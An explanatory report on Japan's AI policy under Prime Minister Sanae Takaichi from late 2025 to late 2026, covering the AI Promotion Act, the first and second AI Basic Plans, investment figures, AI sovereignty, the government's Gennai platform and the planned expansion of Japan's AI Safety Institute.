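# Japanese AI policy under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, from October 2025

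## From the AI law to the first AI Basic Plan, May to December 2025

Sanae Takaichi succeeded Shigeru Ishiba as prime minister in October 2025. Weeks earlier, Japan's first law on artificial intelligence had come fully into force, and Ishiba's government had begun drafting the national AI plan that the law requires. Takaichi's government finished that plan in December 2025 and replaced it with a second in July 2026. Over the same period, it tied AI to public investment and economic security, and set out to enlarge the national institute that tests AI for safety. Japan uses and builds less AI than its main competitors, so its policy aims to spread the technology at least as much as to contain its risks.

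### The law Takaichi inherited

On 28 May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Promotion Act (Act No. 53 of 2025), a law on how the country researches, develops and uses AI. Parts of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September. According to a summary in the Cabinet Office's *Progress of Deliberations in the Expert Panel on AI Strategy* (2025), the law was needed because Japan lagged in developing and using AI and much of the public felt uneasy about the technology. The criminal code and industry-specific laws still apply to AI, and the Act adds a structure for planning, guidance and investigation. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no monetary penalties for those that do not.

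Three articles of the AI law matter most for what followed. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines for the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Article 16 requires it to gather information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and work out responses, which can include guidance and advice to the companies involved. Article 18 requires a national AI Basic Plan.

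The Act also created the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes every Cabinet minister. It can ask ministries and agencies for cooperation, and it approves the AI Basic Plan before the Cabinet does. Cabinet Office officials drafted the first plan, and an expert panel of academics, lawyers and executives, led by the University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo, reviewed it. The headquarters approved the plan on 19 December 2025 in a meeting that lasted ten minutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the AI Strategic Headquarters, Third Meeting* (2025).

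Two existing institutions appear in all the drafts. J-AISI, Japan's AI Safety Institute, is a small government body that works on how to evaluate AI systems and their risks. It was founded in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. The Hiroshima AI Process is a framework of voluntary principles for advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023 while it chaired the G7 group of large democracies.

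### How far behind Japan was

The communications ministry's 2025 white paper put the share of people who had used generative AI at 26.7% in Japan, 68.8% in the United States and 81.2% in China. The gap with the United States was wider in private AI investment, which Stanford University's AI Index put at $0.93 billion in Japan and $109 billion in the United States in 2024, about 117 times as much. Matsuo raised Japan's lag in the government's growth-strategy discussions in November. Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *On Investment in AI as the Core of Growth Strategy* put Japan's private AI investment at less than a hundredth of the American level and its government investment at less than a thirtieth. The government ratio should be treated with some caution because it uses an American total of $329 billion over five years, which is hard to reconcile with federal AI budgets.

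The plan the Cabinet adopted contains none of these numbers. In it, the government wrote that AI "is not yet actively used in daily life and work", and that Japan trailed even some smaller economies in AI investment and development by a margin that grew each year. It partly blamed a poor understanding of what AI can do and what risks it carries. It also presented AI as a remedy for the older problems of a shrinking population, weak domestic investment and stagnant wages. Slides from the Cabinet Office (2026) later showed that the working-age population outside Tokyo had fallen by about a fifth in 30 years, or some 15 million people, and that real wages per person had risen by about 3% in a period when American wages rose by about 50%.

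The usage figure was soon out of date. In February 2026 the secretariat of the Consumer Commission, a government advisory body, screened 30,001 people aged ten and over to find users of generative AI, according to its *Survey of Generative AI Users* (2026). Kyakkan Nippon's *Users Surge to 55%, Led by Teenagers* (2026) reports that 55% of people in that age range used it. The commission's survey was online, so it left out people who don't use the internet, and its sample differed from the ministry's. The two figures therefore don't establish that usage doubled in a year. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people had taken up AI before the plan could have had much effect.

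### Four drafts in four months

The Headquarters received the first outline of the plan on 12 September 2025, when Ishiba was still prime minister. Three more texts followed under Takaichi: a fuller outline in November, a complete draft in early December, and the version that the Headquarters approved on 19 December and the Cabinet adopted on 23 December.

| | September outline | November skeleton | Early December draft | Text of 19 December |
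|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to Takaichi's growth policy | None | AI at the core of "crisis-management investment" | Same | Same |
| Responsible ministries | None named | Named for each measure | Same | Same |
| Means of investment | None named | Economic security law, tax measures | Adds small-business policy and research tax breaks | Adds a call to attract private money, with no sum |
| J-AISI | "Drastic" strengthening | Role extends beyond safety | Same | Staff to double at once, with Britain's institute as the benchmark |
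| Payment to creators whose work AI uses | Transparency only | Guidelines on payment | Same | Payment encouraged, no guidelines on it promised |
| Checks on progress | Follow-up by the Headquarters | Same | Same | Adds "appropriate benchmarks" |

Most of the plan's substance predates Takaichi. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the AI Basic Plan (Discussion Draft)*, from September, already has the three principles and four policies of the final text, and the slogan about becoming the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. It already includes the aim of securing Japan's "autonomy and indispensability", where indispensability means holding technology or supplies that other countries cannot easily do without. It also covers AI for defence and policing.

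The new government tied AI policy to investment. Takaichi uses "crisis-management investment" (the official English version says "risk management investment") for public and private spending that reduces national risks while raising growth. The Cabinet Office's November *Outline of the AI Basic Plan* puts AI at the centre of that policy. It also includes the supply chains for AI infrastructure and says that the state and companies should invest strategically, with help from the economic security law. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Expert Panel on AI Strategy, Second Meeting* (2025) record that Kimi Onoda, Takaichi's minister for AI strategy, made the link explicit on 4 November. She told members that drawing public and private investment into trustworthy AI and turning it into an industry was exactly what the prime minister meant by crisis-management investment.

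Other differences probably owe little to the change of prime minister. The September outline included a note that officials would keep adding measures, and any government would have had to assign these to ministries. The retreat on payment to creators followed advice from the panel. On 5 December the lawyer Atsushi Okada asked for wording that gave transparency and payment equal weight instead of leaning too far towards payment. In November two panel members had objected to the phrase "turning to the counteroffensive", one because it cast Japan as a country trying to catch up and the other because people abroad might misunderstand it. The government kept the phrase in Japanese, and the official translators rendered it as "strategic offensive".

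### What happened to the 50% and 80% targets

On 6 December, the news agency Jiji Press reported on a draft of the plan that it had obtained the day before (*Japan Aims to Raise Public AI Use to 80 Pct*, 2025). According to Jiji, the government aimed to raise the share of the public using AI to 50% at first and eventually to 80%, and to attract about ¥1 trillion of private investment in research and development.

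Those figures do not appear in the English version of the adopted plan, in the Japanese text that the Headquarters approved (the Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan (Draft)* of 19 December), or even in the early December draft that the Cabinet Office published. Jiji must have seen another version, or a paper that accompanied the draft. No minutes of the panel or the Headquarters contain a decision to drop the numbers, but the panel's discussions offer a likely reason.

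Members had argued about targets for a month. In November Masaya Mori of the advertising group Hakuhodo DY favoured quantitative goals for every generation. As an example for government, he suggested making 90% of working documents readable by AI within two years. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo feared that a simple usage target would lead organisations to adopt AI just to meet it, and proposed counting shared examples of successful use instead. Okada pointed out that figures quickly become outdated in such a fast-moving field, and that they draw resources towards whatever is being measured.

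By 5 December, the day Jiji obtained its draft, opinion had shifted towards delaying numerical targets. The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Expert Panel on AI Strategy, Third Meeting* (2025) show Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC welcoming such targets as a step forward. But the lawyer Shinnosuke Fukuoka, who wanted investment figures in the plan, warned that numbers without a basis would damage its credibility and saw no need to force them in at that point. Matsuo, who chaired the meeting, also preferred careful work to haste.

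In the final text the government therefore promises to set "appropriate benchmarks" and monitor them. It deferred investment targets to a fuller plan, which Takaichi ordered on 19 December to be ready by the summer of 2026. A working group on industrial structure took up the question of these targets in February, according to the Cabinet Office's *Towards Revision of the AI Basic Plan* (2026). The "more than ¥1 trillion" that Takaichi mentioned on 19 December is public money, so it is a different sum from the one in Jiji's report. At the 19 December meeting Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, still spoke of making Japan the country with the highest rate of AI use in the world.

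A 50% target would have been weak because, if the Consumer Commission's survey is roughly right, Japan had passed 50% within about two months of the plan's adoption.

### The plan as adopted

The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) is subtitled "Japan Rebooted" through "Trustworthy AI". The government uses "trustworthy AI" to mean AI that is safe, transparent and fair, and it hopes trustworthiness will give Japan an advantage over competitors with more money. The plan sets out three principles: the government should promote innovation and mitigate risk together, adapt policy quickly through a repeated cycle of planning and checking, and treat domestic and foreign policy as one.

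The measures fall under four policies. The first is to use AI, starting with the government's own staff and extending to local authorities, hospitals, farms and small companies. The second is to create AI, and covers data, chips, data centres, Japanese-language models and "physical AI", which acts in the real world through robots and vehicles. The third is to make AI trustworthy through J-AISI, guidelines, diplomacy in the Hiroshima AI Process and action against AI-assisted crime. The fourth is to work with AI, and covers retraining, schools, the effect on jobs and who is liable when an AI system causes an accident.

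The plan lists the ministries responsible for each measure and marks the lead ministry where several share the work. The Digital Agency, for instance, leads on AI in central government, and the industry ministry leads on AI chips. This makes it possible to ask a particular minister what has been done, but it is harder to ask whether it was done on time, because almost nothing in the plan has a date. In November Okada had urged the drafters to state both timelines and responsible bodies, whatever they decided about numerical targets, but they consistently stated only the responsible bodies. The English text provides for revision "in principle annually", and the Japanese says that the government will change the plan every year for the time being.

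### Does using AI lead to building it?

The plan rests on one economic argument, which the government calls a virtuous cycle from "utilization" to "development". Workplaces apply AI to their own problems, record what they learn as data, and share it with other organisations. Japanese developers use the data to build AI suited to those problems, and better products bring more users. The government concedes that Japan has lost the race in scale of investment, but is betting that value is moving from giant general models to applications for particular industries, where Japan has factories, hospitals and laboratories with good data.

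Ren Ito, a co-founder of the Tokyo company Sakana AI, told the panel in November that developers can now build new models out of existing ones, and that later training can adapt a model to Japanese culture and values. Both routes depend less on scale than training a large model from scratch, though Ito added that the later training still takes heavy investment. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony thought it unrealistic to expect Japan to suddenly produce a technology giant, and recommended building on openly available models.

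The step from use to data is doubtful. When a Japanese company uses an American chatbot, domestic developers gain nothing unless the company keeps a record and agrees to share it. Companies have good reasons not to share, and the drafters evidently noticed, because they added protection of trade secrets to the passages on data between early December and 19 December. The plan also provides for a platform to link data between organisations, for government data in machine-readable form, and for a change to the privacy law that would make it easier to use personal data in AI development. The cycle does not work without these measures, all of which were still to come in December 2025.

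Whether wider use helps domestic AI development also depends on the kind of use. In the February survey, 72% of generative AI users used chatbots, and more than nine in ten respondents used AI for less than an hour at a time. Using AI for homework help or travel tips does little to improve a model meant to run a production line. Public use could therefore rise from 26.7% to 80% with little effect on domestic development, which is another reason not to regret the missing target. In December, panel members proposed better measures, such as how far companies had changed the way they work or whether AI had raised productivity. The argument that wider use helps development is strongest where the state or a company controls both the AI system and the records of its use, as with Gennai, the government's own AI platform, where the Digital Agency logs how officials of each rank use the system.

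### Orders and guidelines

Takaichi closed the Headquarters meeting of 19 December with what she called seven instructions. Six were numbered: to make thorough use of Gennai across government, to drastically strengthen J-AISI, to develop a domestic general-purpose model for physical AI, to develop and introduce trustworthy AI services that solve social problems, to host an AI summit in Japan as soon as possible, and to promote public and private AI investment as crisis-management investment. The seventh was the order for a fuller plan.

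The Headquarters approved the Article 13 guidelines at the same meeting. They ask organisations to take voluntary steps to ensure the "appropriateness" of AI research, development and use. The November draft set out considerations for research institutions, businesses and ordinary citizens, under headings such as transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. Among the panel members, Okada thought the draft focused too much on developers, since companies that only offer or use AI also need to be transparent and safe. Okada also thought its wording differed for no clear reason from existing government guidance for AI businesses. Shinichi Yamaguchi, a panel member who studies online society, worried that citizens would mistake the section addressed to them for a list of legal duties. By December the text included elements of the reporting system under the Hiroshima AI Process, in which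 companies publish accounts of how they manage AI risks.

The public had little time to comment. A seven-day consultation in November on the outlines of both documents drew 603 comments on the plan and 352 on the guidelines, the latter mostly about disinformation and intellectual property. A second consultation, on the full text of the guidelines, ran from 5 to 11 December. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained about the pace then and again when the government revised the plan. In its *Opinions on the AI Basic Plan* (2026), it asked for a comment period of about a month.

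### Rules without penalties

Nobody on the panel called for fines, but several members doubted that the guidelines would change anything as they stood. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, wanted continuous monitoring of whether companies followed them, regular talks with the most influential providers, and compliance to count in government procurement of AI. Akiko Murakami, the head of J-AISI, said that without concrete measures the exercise would end as empty theory. Naganuma said that a firm that already manages its risks cannot tell what the guidelines require it to change, or what it gains by showing that it complies. She suggested giving companies credit for voluntary openness, alongside the reporting of accidents. Ema had proposed something similar in November, modelled on investment funds that favour responsible companies.

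The government's case for voluntary rules rests on the two problems that led to the law, slow adoption of AI and public fear of it. Heavy obligations could slow adoption further, while having no rules would leave the public's fears unanswered. Guidelines are also quicker to revise than statutes, and the criminal code and industry laws still cover the worst conduct. The Cabinet Office's intellectual property secretariat told the panel that it was important to issue guidelines first and win the public's understanding. Murakami agreed, but wanted work on new legislation to continue in parallel. Some companies had another reason to favor voluntary rules. Yosuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, did not want copyright rules that were stricter for Japanese firms than for their foreign competitors, and Naganuma warned of the cost of duties that exist only in Japan.

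This is a reasonable case for a country with few large AI developers of its own, but it depends on someone checking whether companies comply. The adopted plan assigns the Headquarters to monitor the government's own measures, but for the guidelines it provides only "thorough dissemination to stakeholders". Article 16 would allow the government to investigate how companies behave. Ikegai had asked the government to work out how that power relates to the guidelines, but it had not yet done so when the Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

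## Public investment, economic security and domestic AI

On 4 November 2025, two weeks after taking office, Takaichi promised a new growth strategy by the following summer. It would concentrate investment on 17 areas, including AI and shipbuilding, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Draw Up New Growth Strategy Next Summer* (2025). She planned to commit money several years at a time and to use the public sector as a customer, for instance through defence procurement.

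The 17 strategic areas are also targets for crisis-management investment. A chip factory would qualify, for example, because it makes Japan safer and gives it more to sell. The term is loose enough to cover almost anything, since most industries arguably reduce some national risk, and 17 areas is a lot for a policy meant to concentrate investment. AI fits the term better than most because Japan depends on other countries for so much of it.

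### Why dependence worries the government

Japanese companies and ministries rely heavily on American AI models and cloud services. This adds to what officials call the "digital deficit", the gap between what Japan pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them. In the First AI Basic Plan, the government presented exports of Japanese AI as a way to shrink the gap but gave no figure for it, as the extracts in *Towards Revision of the AI Basic Plan* show. The policy of rapid AI adoption works against this aim in the short run, because each new subscription to a foreign model adds to the deficit.

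The other concern is control, because a foreign supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and its government can order it to stop selling. A ministry that had rebuilt its work around one model would then struggle to function. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) therefore promises "resilience against disruptions" in government, defence and critical infrastructure. *AI White Paper 2.0*, published in May 2026 by the ruling Liberal Democratic Party's AI committee, also calls for several models and several ways of evaluating them, so that users can compare what each system maximises and which values it puts first.

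### The money

The Cabinet Office's *Directions for Strengthening the AISI (Draft)* (2026) reproduces Takaichi's instructions of 19 December 2025. In them, she said that the autumn economic package had already provided more than ¥400 billion for AI measures. She also promised to invest over ¥1 trillion "for the time being", so that companies could better predict what the state would do. She gave no end date, so they can't tell how quickly the money will be spent.

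She also promised a new tax break for investment and a more generous one for research, and told ministers to ask companies in their sectors to invest in response. By July 2026 the government was listing a tax scheme for productivity-raising equipment, apparently the new investment tax break, among its tools for AI. Such schemes reduce state revenue rather than increase spending, and the government gave no figure for the lost revenue in the plan.

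| Sum | Purpose | Who pays | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over ¥400 billion | AI measures in the autumn 2025 package | State | Not specified | Budgeted |
| ¥387.3 billion | Foundation model for robots | State, through the economy ministry | Fiscal 2026 | Budgeted |
| Over ¥1 trillion | AI measures in general | State | "For the time being" | Promised |
| About ¥1 trillion | Research and development | Companies | Not specified | Goal in a December 2025 draft, absent from the adopted plan |
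| ¥23.1 trillion | Vertical AI | State and companies | To fiscal 2040 | Projected |
| ¥10.5 trillion | Physical AI, especially robots | State and companies | To fiscal 2040 | Projected |
| ¥68.0 trillion | Semiconductors | State and companies | To fiscal 2040 | Projected |

Adding these figures together would be misleading, because Takaichi did not say whether her ¥1 trillion includes the ¥400 billion or the robot programme. The private ¥1 trillion in Jiji's report is separate. The budget for fiscal 2027, which starts in April 2027, was not yet settled in early December 2026, since the Cabinet normally approves its draft late in the month.

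The three projections come from a joint meeting of the government's economic and growth councils on 24 June 2026. In the official English translation of the Second AI Basic Plan, all three mistakenly appear to be investment in semiconductors. In the Cabinet Office's Japanese text, only the ¥68.0 trillion is for semiconductors, specifically those at the core of "physical intelligent systems", and the other two sums are for vertical and physical AI. About two-thirds of the ¥101.6 trillion total would therefore go into chips. The government does not say how much of the total would come from the state and how much from companies. It also expects faster adoption of AI to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain.

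Japan projects ¥33.6 trillion for vertical and physical AI together over roughly 15 years, which is less than private AI investment in the United States in a single year. The Cabinet Office's July slides put the American figure at $285.9 billion, or about ¥43 trillion at ¥150 to the dollar. The two figures may cover different kinds of spending, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

### A foundation model for robots

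The industry ministry is in charge of the domestic foundation model for physical AI that Takaichi ordered in December 2025. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. This one would be multimodal, handling images, sound and other data as well as text. Robot makers and their customers could build their own models on it instead of starting from scratch.

The Liberal Democratic Party puts the programme's fiscal 2026 budget at ¥387.3 billion and describes two goals. By 2027 the programme should produce a base for AI agents that performs as well as the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international measure of overall AI performance. By 2029 AI should be able to carry out real-world tasks, including specialist work. In its passage on the programme, the party does not name any participating companies or report any results. Two months later,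 in the Second AI Basic Plan, the government still listed the model as something for the ministry to promote, and again did not name any companies or describe any progress.

The 2027 goal is strange for a robotics programme, because a model can do well on a general index without ever controlling a robot arm. The top score also keeps rising, so the ministry has in effect promised to catch the leading American and Chinese developers where they are strongest, in about a year and a half. Early in 2026, a member of the government's working group on industrial structure had advised against trying to do this. In recorded comments, the member said that the performance of foundation models depends heavily on computing power and data, and that Japan was unlikely to win by competing directly with countries that were several years ahead and had vastly larger budgets.

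The goal still has some merit. A robot that works among people has to understand instructions and plan its actions, and a weak general model would limit whatever companies built on it. But this is a reason to have access to a strong model, which Japan could also get by adapting a foreign one with published weights.

### From national models to AI sovereignty

The ruling party's committee had similar doubts about national models. It warned that "sovereign AI", a term now used in many countries, would be an inadequate strategy if it came to mean only owning a home-grown general model. It proposed "AI sovereignty" instead, a middle course between making everything at home and depending entirely on others. Japan would develop its own technology where it had to, share the work with friendly countries in other areas, and ensure it could switch suppliers. Companies would remain free to buy the best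 technology in the world for ordinary commercial uses.

The government adopted the term in the Second AI Basic Plan. Its version covers everything "from minerals to software" and has two parts, strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability.

Autonomy means that a country can keep its systems running when a supplier fails or refuses to sell. The government gives the example of running several AI models side by side, so that work can continue if one company withdraws. Indispensability means that other countries need something from Japan that they cannot easily get elsewhere. This gives Japan bargaining power, because a country that cuts it off risks losing that supply. A country could have either without the other. One with its own modest AI models and no important exports would be fairly autonomous but have little bargaining power. A country that supplied the world's chipmakers would be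 indispensable, but if it rented all its AI from abroad, it could still lose access to it.

Japan is closer to the second case. According to the white paper, Japan has 28% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, second to the United States, and 53% of the market for the main chip materials, more than any other country. Its share is much higher in some niches, such as 78% in photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits on chips. The party wants sales of chips made in Japan to reach ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040.

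These shares are a real strength, but they are hard to use for protection. If an American company withdrew an AI service, withholding photoresists in retaliation would probably hurt Japan's own exporters and the friendly countries the policy relies on. The shares would be more useful for deterring a deliberate, large-scale cut-off by a government, and in negotiations over access to chips. The party also notes that Japan's position in some types of equipment is shrinking. Indispensability therefore cannot replace autonomy for systems in a ministry or a power grid, which have to keep working during a dispute.

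The party's language has changed more than the spending. The party now describes domestic production as a means to sovereignty rather than an end in itself, yet the ¥387.3 billion goes to a domestic general-purpose model. One could defend this spending as the autonomous part of the strategy, but the case would be stronger if the government said which uses require a Japanese model and which could run on a foreign one.

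### The bet on vertical and physical AI

To make vertical AI, developers take a general model and add an industry's data, rules and specialist terms, either by training the model further or by letting it look them up. They then build the model into the way people in that industry work. The Cabinet Office's example is a system that MUFG Bank and Sakana AI developed for lending to Japanese companies. It analyses the borrower, runs financial simulations and drafts the documents for approval. In July 2026 the two companies were testing it on real cases. The government hopes that vertical AI will capture experienced workers' knowledge as data that physical AI can later use.

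One reason for the investment is Japan's shortage of workers. The Cabinet Office cites an estimate by the research company Mizuho Research & Technologies that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working hours, equivalent to about 12 million workers. Another reason is the opportunity to use Japan's industrial and medical data, which may be more valuable now that developers have used much of the text on the internet. The white paper cites a forecast that the domestic market for vertical AI will reach about ¥3 trillion in 2030.

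The bet on specialised models could fail in several ways, including if better general models make them unnecessary. The party cites this possibility as a reason to move quickly. One adviser to the working group expected the very rapid gains of recent years to end, which would leave room for specialised systems. But by July the government wrote that the situation had changed significantly in just six months.

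Factory data may also remain scattered across separate companies, which store it in different formats and whose staff see tidying it as extra work. Another adviser complained that Japan had debated data for years and changed nothing, and the working group on the plan conceded that earlier data strategies had not succeeded. The Second AI Basic Plan encourages people to use data before they have fully organised it. The Diet has also amended the privacy law (Act No. 56 of 2026) so that companies can share personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development that counts as statistical work. The software that collects and organises an industry's data is also a weak point because a few foreign companies are coming to dominate it. Without a Japanese alternative, the country could build vertical AI but still depend on foreign companies for this software.

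Japan's traditional strength in robotics does not guarantee success in humanoids. The Cabinet Office's slides compare five American humanoid robots, three Chinese and one Norwegian, but none from Japan. China's Unitree made or shipped 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and Toyota has introduced an American one at a plant in Canada. Japan remains strong in industrial robots and precision parts, so it may do better supplying humanoid makers than competing with them.

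Foreign developers of self-driving cars increasingly train one AI system to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, and such systems improve as they gather driving data. The white paper says Japanese systems still mostly depend on hand-written rules and detailed maps. It also says a domestic carmaker's vehicles are expected to start using technology from Britain's Wayve on Japanese roads in fiscal 2027. If foreign systems gather most of the data on those roads, Japanese developers will find it harder each year to catch up.

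Given this uncertainty, one adviser said that newcomers can still enter physical AI because it is hard, and that Japan should keep several options open, including new kinds of language model. The adviser compared this to a mahjong hand that any of several tiles can complete.

### Gennai as a test case

Gennai is a good test of these ideas because the state runs the system and employs its users. The Digital Agency built it and opened it to its own staff in May 2025. Several hundred people in other ministries began to try it in January 2026, according to AiSeek's *Japan to launch major trial of Genai AI platform* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of the agency's announcements. On 28 May the agency began a trial for about 180,000 employees across all ministries and agencies, which runs until March 2027. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 pays for this trial. Full use should begin in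 fiscal 2027, when ministries will probably have to pay from their own budgets, which would give them more reason to ask whether Gennai is worth the cost.

The Second AI Basic Plan is worded as though 180,000 officials were already using AI. About 100,000 had access to Gennai, the government's AI, on 29 May, about six weeks before the Cabinet adopted the plan, according to AiSeek's *Government AI 'Gennai' launches large-scale pilot for about 180,000 officials* (2026). This roughly met Takaichi's order to make Gennai available to more than 100,000 people from May.

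In the agency's first user survey, 31.2% of respondents said they used Gennai rarely or never, according to AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026). Just over half felt it saved them at least an hour a week. The agency estimated the average saving at about 1.83 hours per user, or a little under 5% of a 40-hour week, which is a useful gain if it is accurate. Multiplying that average by 180,000 would be unwise, because many of those people had no access in May and nearly a third of respondents hardly used the system.

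The agency is now applying AI to the preparation of ministers' answers to Diet questions, a task that keeps officials at work late into the night. At the end of October 2026 it released a trial tool that searches past answers and drafts replies, while officials remain responsible for the final text, according to News On Japan's *Japan Introduces AI to Reduce Civil Servants' Workloads* (2026). The agency plans a full launch for the Diet session that starts in January 2027, according to AiSeek's *Digital Agency offers prototype AI tool to help draft Diet answers* (2026). Time saved on these answers would be easier to measure than a general impression of efficiency.

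The government calls Gennai an embodiment of AI sovereignty because ministries can choose between models without depending too much on one supplier, though some of the technology is American. *Japan's Digital Agency to Add OpenAI's Frontier LLM Service to 'Gennai'* (2026), which AiSeek published on 27 November 2026, is about a service for the agency's own staff. The decision to add OpenAI's service was probably more than a year old by then, and may predate Takaichi's government. Gennai had already spread beyond the agency's staff by January 2026. Also on 27 November, AiSeek presented results from Gennai's first three months, in 2025, as news in *Digital Agency releases staff generative AI usage data* (2026). The OpenAI decision therefore probably came before the sovereignty policy of July 2026, and is not evidence of a retreat from it.

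That policy allows foreign suppliers, so using OpenAI does not contradict it either. In October 2025, Takaichi met Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, thanked him for cooperation that included AI in government, and asked for more investment in Japan. But a choice between American models protects ministries only if one company fails, not if the American government restricts them all. To guard against such restrictions, Gennai needs Japanese models good enough to take over essential work. The government promises "active use" of such models in the Second AI Basic Plan, but it sets no target share, deadline or test of whether ministries could manage with them alone.

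### Third behind the United States and China

On 25 November 2026 the government showed the ruling party an outline of the economic security sections of Japan's three main national security documents, which it plans to revise by the end of the year. The sections will include the aim of becoming a leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). Under the outline, the government would also reduce reliance on foreign AI, concentrate investment in automated driving and physical AI, and seek a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable. The party broadly approved the outline.

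Third place is a plausible aim for Japan, which has strong chip suppliers, robot makers and a large economy, and it does not require matching American or Chinese spending. The government also argues that diplomacy and defence will depend on economic and technological strength. If so, AI belongs in the security documents, where it can compete with ships and missiles for funding. A stated national aim may also reassure companies that support will outlast one budget.

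The main difficulty is that nobody has said what Japan should be third in. Japan ranked 48th in early 2026 on Microsoft's measure of how widely people use generative AI, with 22.5% of the population using it, while China ranked 59th. A country could rise in that ranking without gaining any of the technological strength that the government wants. Private investment or the quality of domestic models would better match the government's aim, but Japan starts far behind the leaders on both and has smaller, determined rivals.

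Public debt is a further objection, though a weaker one at present. Japan's gross public debt is more than twice its annual economic output, and money borrowed for AI adds to it. The ¥1 trillion that Takaichi has promised is less than 0.2% of a year's output, too little to change the country's finances. But the investment projected to fiscal 2040 averages nearly ¥7 trillion a year, or about 1% of output, and the burden on taxpayers depends on how much of that companies provide. The debt would be easier to carry if productivity grew as fast as projected. Since two-thirds of the projected investment is for chips, much of the financial risk depends on whether Japan can sell the chips it makes.

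## The expansion of Japan's AI Safety Institute

The government's hopes for trustworthy AI depend on the ability to test AI systems, which is J-AISI's job. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, a month after Britain founded the first of its kind. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research bodies take part in its work. It had only 31 staff of its own when Takaichi took office, including people who also worked for its host agency or for the research institute RIKEN. J-AISI's *Overview and 2024–25 Results* (2026) puts the number of full-time staff at 20. The director, Akiko Murakami, works part-time, according to *Japanese and South Korean AI Safety Institutes Hold First Joint Technical Meeting* (Akinai, 2026). She is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo Holdings. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 gave the institute ¥380 million.

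With these resources, J-AISI mainly wrote guides for companies. One sets out ten aspects of safety to consider when evaluating an AI system. Another explains red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. J-AISI also compared Japan's guidelines for AI businesses with American ones and led joint testing exercises with institutes abroad.

The Cabinet Office's *Response to the Ruling Party's AI Proposals*, from January 2026, said that J-AISI could neither build evaluation tools nor test AI models itself. NEC and other contractors had built J-AISI's tool for detecting harmful output, and the National Institute of Informatics had prepared its data for testing Japanese-language answers. J-AISI did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money. It was arguing for more of both, so it had reason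 to play down the joint tests, but J-AISI's list of publications largely supports its account.

### The agreement with Anthropic

On 29 October 2025, about a week after Takaichi took office, J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic. It covers sharing information and good practice on evaluating models, developing tools and benchmarks for measuring their capabilities and risks, and exchanging views on the technology's direction. In November, Anthropic briefed J-AISI on a cyber-espionage campaign in which, by Anthropic's account, a group backed by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model to do 80–90% of the work.

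The government's summaries of the memorandum do not mention access to unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute already had privileged access to leading models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. J-AISI also signed a memorandum with OpenAI in May 2026. Under the government's April 2026 design, J-AISI would evaluate new products from companies that have signed memoranda.

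### Sixty, a hundred or two hundred people

By 12 December 2025, a draft of the First AI Basic Plan called for J-AISI's staff to double "immediately" from about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). On 19 December, Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 people, as in Britain. The Liberal Democratic Party asked for 60 the same day.

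| Source of the target | Staff | Increase from 31 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Basic Plan | About 62 | 31 | "Immediately" |
| Ruling party's proposals | 60 | 29 | As soon as possible |
| Takaichi's instruction | 200 | 169 | None |
| J-AISI's January 2026 slides | 60, then about 100 | 29, then 69 | None |
| April 2026 roadmap | 60, then 100 | 29, then 69 | Apparently fiscal 2026, then fiscal 2028 |

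The first two targets are effectively the same, but Takaichi's is more than three times as large. Under the roadmap, J-AISI would reach only half of Takaichi's target of 200 people by March 2029, the end of fiscal 2028. If it then kept growing by 20 people a year, the pace planned between fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2028, it would reach 200 in fiscal 2033.

In its January slides, J-AISI described about 100 people as comparable to Britain's level, a month after Takaichi had put that level at 200. J-AISI may have been counting only specialists, since the Cabinet Office's comparison lists more than 200 staff at the British institute in September 2025, including 90 experts. Britain was also aiming for 300, so the level Japan is trying to match is rising.

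### What the ruling party proposed

The Liberal Democratic Party set J-AISI two main goals: to become an institute that AI developers worldwide ask to evaluate their most advanced models before release, and to get better at evaluating AI's role in cyberattacks and defence. J-AISI would at first rely on other public bodies and private companies for the technical work, and later do more of it itself.

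To find the staff, the party asked every ministry to lend people to J-AISI, and ministries concerned with digital policy to lend several. It also wanted J-AISI to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn. Higher pay matters because these specialists could work for AI companies instead. J-AISI itself wanted to offer permanent jobs rather than fixed-term ones, and worried that working there did little for a researcher's career.

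J-AISI had hoped for about 25 people on loan. By April 2026 the Cabinet Office was arranging for 13, to arrive between April and July and stay for one or two years. Five would work on safety guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health and finance, three on security, three on administration, one on international work and one on surveys of how people use AI. Even if all 13 came, J-AISI would have 44 people and would need to hire 16 more to reach 60. Because the loans are short, some staff will leave soon after learning the job, but the loans also spread knowledge of AI safety through the ministries, which was one of the party's aims.

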